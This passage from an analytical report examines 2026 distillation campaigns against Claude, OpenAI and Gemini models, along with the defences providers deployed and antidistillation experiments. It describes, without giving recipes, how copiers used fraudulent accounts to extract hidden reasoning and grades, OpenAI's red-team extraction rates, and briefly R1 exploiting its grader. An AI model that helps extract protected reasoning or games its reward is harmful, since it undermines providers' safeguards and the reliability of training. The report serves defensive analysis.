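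Ding and colleagues used a questionnaire to test how informative readers found the traces. In 124 comparisons by 31 people, most judged the reordered traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries. This is encouraging, but the questionnaire didn't test whether people could use the traces. These methods often delete the passages where the model identified its mistake, which a developer looking for that mistake would need. Without them, a reader of the trace for 1071 and 462 would see 157 change to 147 with no explanation.

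The main counterargument is that a copier doesn't have to train on the trace as it arrives. If the text contains the reasoning, another model can rewrite it in a form that suits the student, much as the Oxford group's small Llama model expanded summaries into worked solutions. To prevent this, a trace would have to be easy for people to follow but hard for a language model to paraphrase, and language models paraphrase clear text well. Ding and colleagues needed only a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reorder their traces, and a similar one could presumably put the steps back in order. Javaheri and colleagues add that watermarks in generated text, which also rely on subtle patterns, often disappear when someone rephrases it.

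*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of responses to suspicious requests. It reports that the method withstands light paraphrasing but concedes that a capable rewriting model can substantially weaken it. The defence also needs a detector that catches most of the copier's requests. When half or fewer of the training responses had the altered style, the student model did about as well as one trained on none.

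Damage to a trace's content is harder to undo than damage to its style or order, but it also makes the trace less useful to the reader. In *The Distillation Game*, the traces that the adaptive student ranked lowest were ones a person would also discard, such as a page repeating the word "raiding". A language model, whose ratings largely agreed with a person's, rated traces from Product-of-Experts as easier to check, but an adaptive student still learned most of what it could have learned from unaltered traces.

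So the realistic case for altered traces is that they might serve customers better than a summary without helping copiers much more, but the evidence for this is thin. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues also trained their Llama student on reasoning text returned by three commercial models, and it reached 52% to 55% on GSM8K, slightly more than the adaptive students got from altered traces. But those teachers were stronger, and the student reached only 57% with unaltered traces, which leaves little room for differences. A fair comparison would use summaries and altered traces from the same teacher, on the long security tasks where OpenAI's students gained most from full traces.

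## The distillation campaigns of 2026

In 2026, American providers began to publish details of copying by rival companies. These accounts are much less complete than the records of distillation experiments, in which researchers know exactly which text their student models saw. A provider can count the requests it receives but can't see what a copier does with the replies, so the evidence is much better on what the copiers asked for than on whether the replies improved their models.

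### What the copiers asked for

One of the most detailed accounts is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026. Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It says it is highly confident about who was responsible, based on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by other companies. It traced some accounts to individual researchers at DeepSeek and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

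| Company | Exchanges | What the company wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task, grades for answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision; later, Claude's reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

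Only the two smaller campaigns, DeepSeek's and Moonshot's, sought written reasoning. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for the reasoning behind answers that were already complete. Claude responds to such requests with a new explanation, not its hidden trace. Lee and colleagues found that traces written to reach a known answer can make a capable student model worse, so this text may have been poor training material. Moonshot tried to recover Claude's actual traces, but only in a later phase, and Anthropic doesn't say how many exchanges this involved.

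Most of the traffic was for outputs that remain visible when a provider hides the trace, such as a coding agent's commands and Claude's grades for answers. A copier can have its own model attempt a task several times, ask Claude to grade the attempts, and use the grades as rewards in RL. CNAS explains that this is worth paying for because some work is hard to judge. Any model can check that 1 + 2 = 3, but it takes a very capable one to judge whether a large program still has all its features after conversion to another programming language. A stronger judge might have helped DeepSeek when R1 learned to exploit the one grading it, even if the stronger judge's reasoning had been hidden.

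Google and OpenAI have described campaigns aimed more directly at hidden reasoning. According to CNAS, Google documented one that used more than 100,000 prompts, but did not name the people behind it. OpenAI published its account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, on 30 September. In *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, Johnson (2026) reports that OpenAI noticed a low level of activity on 1 July, then received 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI says it shut the campaign down completely.

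Users averaged four requests each on those two days, compared with almost 700 exchanges per account in Anthropic's February figures. A per-account request limit would hardly have affected the July campaign, so OpenAI had to recognise that the accounts were acting together.

OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it is unclear whether the rest was connected. It published no technical evidence for the attribution and told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. DeepSeek's denial about R1 came before the 2026 accusations and doesn't address the traffic Anthropic describes.

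In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI make broader accusations than either company did. They accuse Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies in Anthropic's post of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say that MiniMax sought chain-of-thought reasoning for its M2 model, an aim Anthropic did not list.

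The advisory may not independently confirm what the companies reported. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the investigation behind the advisory. The agencies presumably relied on the companies' records for at least some of their findings, since the companies are the ones who can see the requests.

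### What they obtained

An exchange includes a reply, so the companies in Anthropic's account collected millions of Claude's answers. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. A third of Lambert's total would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times R1's data, though CNAS writes that even a third would exceed that data "by orders of magnitude".

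The three companies' shares were also very unequal. If exchanges were equally long in every campaign, MiniMax got roughly 120 to 325 billion tokens and DeepSeek only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion. DeepSeek's share was smaller than its fine-tuning set for R1 and was spread over several purposes. A few billion well-chosen tokens are a lot of training data, so DeepSeek's share could still have been useful, but it is much too small to be the main source of a company's progress.

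It is harder to tell how many reasoning traces the copiers obtained. Some could have come from models whose traces were visible, which copiers could collect without getting around any restriction on viewing them. The advisory's lists include Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-20b, which gave users their full reasoning, and preview versions of Gemini 2.5, whose raw traces Google showed on its developer website for a time.

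The July campaign targeted hidden traces, but the 16,000 requests were attempts, as 日本時事新聞 points out. OpenAI hasn't published how many succeeded, though some probably did. OpenAI writes that the operators acted so that "protected reasoning could be reproduced in forms visible to the requester". If every attempt on those two days had worked, the operators would have had 16 times as many traces as the s1 team used to train its model.

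In August 2026, outside researchers recovered hidden traces from three providers' models, and the providers responded with fixes. Hiding the traces from ordinary customers did not protect them that summer from copiers who knew how to recover them.

The advisory also says that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. "Data" could mean answers, grades, tool use or reasoning traces, which differ greatly in what they reveal about the effect of hiding the chain of thought. For the earlier Kimi-K2, the agencies name GPT-4o, which has no hidden chain of thought, as the source.

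### What the defences are for

OpenAI and Anthropic now use several defences together, some of which protect the reasoning in a single conversation. OpenAI uses examples of past successful attacks to train its models to refuse attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. Separate classifiers check requests for such attempts and responses for leaked reasoning. Both companies have also restricted where protected reasoning can be used.

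Other defences are meant to find organised groups. OpenAI looks for links between accounts and removes whole clusters at once. According to webindia123, OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace rose sharply over the summer. OpenAI also shares signs of an attack with other providers, each of which might otherwise see only a few harmless-looking requests.

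Anthropic also tries to deter repeated attempts to extract reasoning. 许 (2026) writes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the company's October announcement, that accounts which keep trying face stricter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

These measures also cost the provider money. According to 许, Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers. That is well above Lambert's estimate for the campaigns Anthropic had disclosed in February, so those campaigns were probably only a small part of the copying. In testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) described a similar conflict between stopping misuse in general and keeping products easy to use, and said companies' efforts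 against misuse have had "mixed success".

OpenAI's revised usage policies, in force since 20 November, deal with copying that involves no hidden traces. 日本時事新聞 reports that they forbid customers to use OpenAI's models to write training data or tasks for a competing model, to grade its answers, or to select its data. This covers most of what the three companies that copied Claude wanted from it. But those companies were already breaking Anthropic's terms, so another rule would probably have done little to stop them unless the provider could detect the violation.

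The American agencies also recommend altering the responses sent to suspected copiers so that the copiers gain less from training on them. This is a form of antidistillation, and it has the weaknesses found in the experiments with altered traces. The same advisory warns that Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. Targeting suspects is better for honest customers than altering everyone's traces, because they see worse responses only when the provider wrongly suspects them.

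### From 54.0% to 0.2%

OpenAI used six AI models as attackers to test its defences against hidden-reasoning extraction. Each attacker could change its approach after seeing how the target responded, and had only the information available to an outside customer. The results below are the average success rates OpenAI published in November.

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
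|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

A copier would choose the easier target, which for the new model is reasoning from the current request, although the first row has attracted most of the attention. At a success rate of 0.9%, collecting a thousand traces would take about 111,000 attacks, compared with fewer than 2,000 at the 54.0% rate. This is a large improvement, and attacks on that scale would be much easier to notice.

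The calculation assumes that every attack has the same chance of success. But the average can be low even if one method works nearly every time, and a copier who found that method would keep using it. The relevant number would then be how many traces the copier could collect before the provider noticed, which depends on how well the provider detects campaigns as well as on the model's safeguards. Skilled people may also find methods that the six attacking models missed.

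OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards between the two columns, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The company has started to apply some of the improved safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would separate the two effects. The published results also omit how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, and a provider could get a very low extraction rate by refusing many of them.

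The test also does not cover copying from answers and summaries, which any customer can collect without an attack. The value of cutting extraction to 0.2% therefore depends on how much full traces add to those answers and summaries. This probably varies with the task, as the Oxford and OpenAI experiments suggest.

Anthropic instead measured real traffic, and in October its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that copiers were harvesting 90 to 99 percent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that copiers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. A copier who used to get 100,000 traces would now get between 1,000 and 10,000. That would be a serious loss for someone training a small model, but a strong student model might need no more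 than a thousand.

A figure from real traffic includes whatever methods copiers use. But Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so copiers who found a method it missed would appear to have stopped. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞. Customers can use Claude through cloud companies too, and CNAS explains that a model's developer may see little or nothing of that traffic. Amazon, for example, promises its customers not to share their inputs or outputs with the companies that supply the models. Copiers could have moved some of their traffic to such services without Anthropic knowing.

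### The move to Gemini

Copiers can also switch to a different model. In December, The Information reported in *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* that Chinese developers were rushing to extract capabilities from Google's latest models after Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down on similar attempts. The article cites unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter.

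If the report is right, the crackdown had some effect, since developers who could still get what they wanted from Claude and GPT-6 would have had less reason to go elsewhere. But some of the interest in the latest Gemini models may simply be because they are new. Copiers tend to follow new releases, whether or not the old source has become harder to use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

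The move is also weak evidence that hiding traces deters copiers by itself, because Google hides Gemini's raw traces too. Gemini and its rivals more likely differ in how strictly each company finds and removes copiers' accounts, or in how well the hidden traces resist extraction.

Anthropic and OpenAI still protect their own models if copiers switch to Google's, but this does much less to slow the copiers down. How much the copiers lose depends on how good a teacher Gemini is for their purposes, and the experiments with QwQ showed that the best model isn't always the best teacher. They would lose more if they wanted a skill at which Claude was well ahead, and Anthropic says the February campaigns targeted such skills.

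The Information's report is therefore stronger evidence that copiers have switched sources than that they are getting less. Anthropic had warned of this in October, when it urged other developers, platforms and resellers to adopt similar defences. If Google also tightens access, copiers will have to choose among weaker providers and open models. The defences would protect the lead of the closed models as a group only if that happened, and only if they stopped copiers from using ordinary answers and grades as well as traces.

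### How much the campaigns helped

Estimates of the benefit of distillation range from decisive to modest. The American agencies make the strongest claim, that distillation is the critical core of the six companies' development. Anthropic says the accused companies' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. Anthropic has long supported limits on chip exports to China, and it uses this claim to defend them, because fast Chinese progress might otherwise suggest that the limits don't work. Just Security concludes more cautiously that China's apparent gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone".

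CNAS infers mainly from the companies' behaviour that distillation is useful to them. They compete fiercely, understand the technology and have put great effort into the campaigns, so the think tank concludes that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" if distillation weren't helping them. It also cites Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. CNAS adds that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed, which would give Chinese developers a reason to take such data from American models.

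This makes it likely that the companies benefited, but it doesn't show by how much. A developer will buy data that saves a few weeks of work, even if it could have built the model without that data. The size of a campaign shows how much the developer hoped to gain. Even the developer may not know how much it actually gained, unless it trained a comparison model without the copied data.

The effect may be smaller, at least for reasoning, because a copier still has to do most of the RL itself. Other laboratories' replications also suggest that R1's method probably works without a rival's traces, and DeepSeek's small share of the February exchanges fits this view. These arguments are weaker for MiniMax and Moonshot, which collected far more exchanges and concentrated on long coding tasks and tool use. Such work is harder to check than mathematics, so a strong model's examples and grades should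 be more useful.

According to CNAS, measuring the gain from distillation would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders have neither the base model nor the two sets of training data, and the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Public test scores can't replace this experiment. CNAS reports that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This could mean that the developers copied programming skills, or that they spent their limited computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

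The closest evidence available comes from students that the providers trained themselves. 许 reports that Anthropic trained one student on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summarised traces. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the second 71.8%, a difference of about 43 problems out of 500. This agrees with OpenAI's security experiment, which also found that students learn more from full traces than from summaries. But it doesn't show what the student would have scored without training on Claude's traces, or whether RL would have closed the gap.

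These experiments show that hidden traces could have helped the accused companies, if they obtained enough of them. No public evidence shows that a hidden trace improved Kimi, M2, Qwen or any other model named in the advisory. The agencies say which American models' data went into several of these models, but they give no measurements of the effect. The most plausible reading is that MiniMax and Moonshot made real gains in agentic coding, mostly from answers, actions and grades that their accounts could see anyway, so hiding the traces would have done little to prevent those gains.
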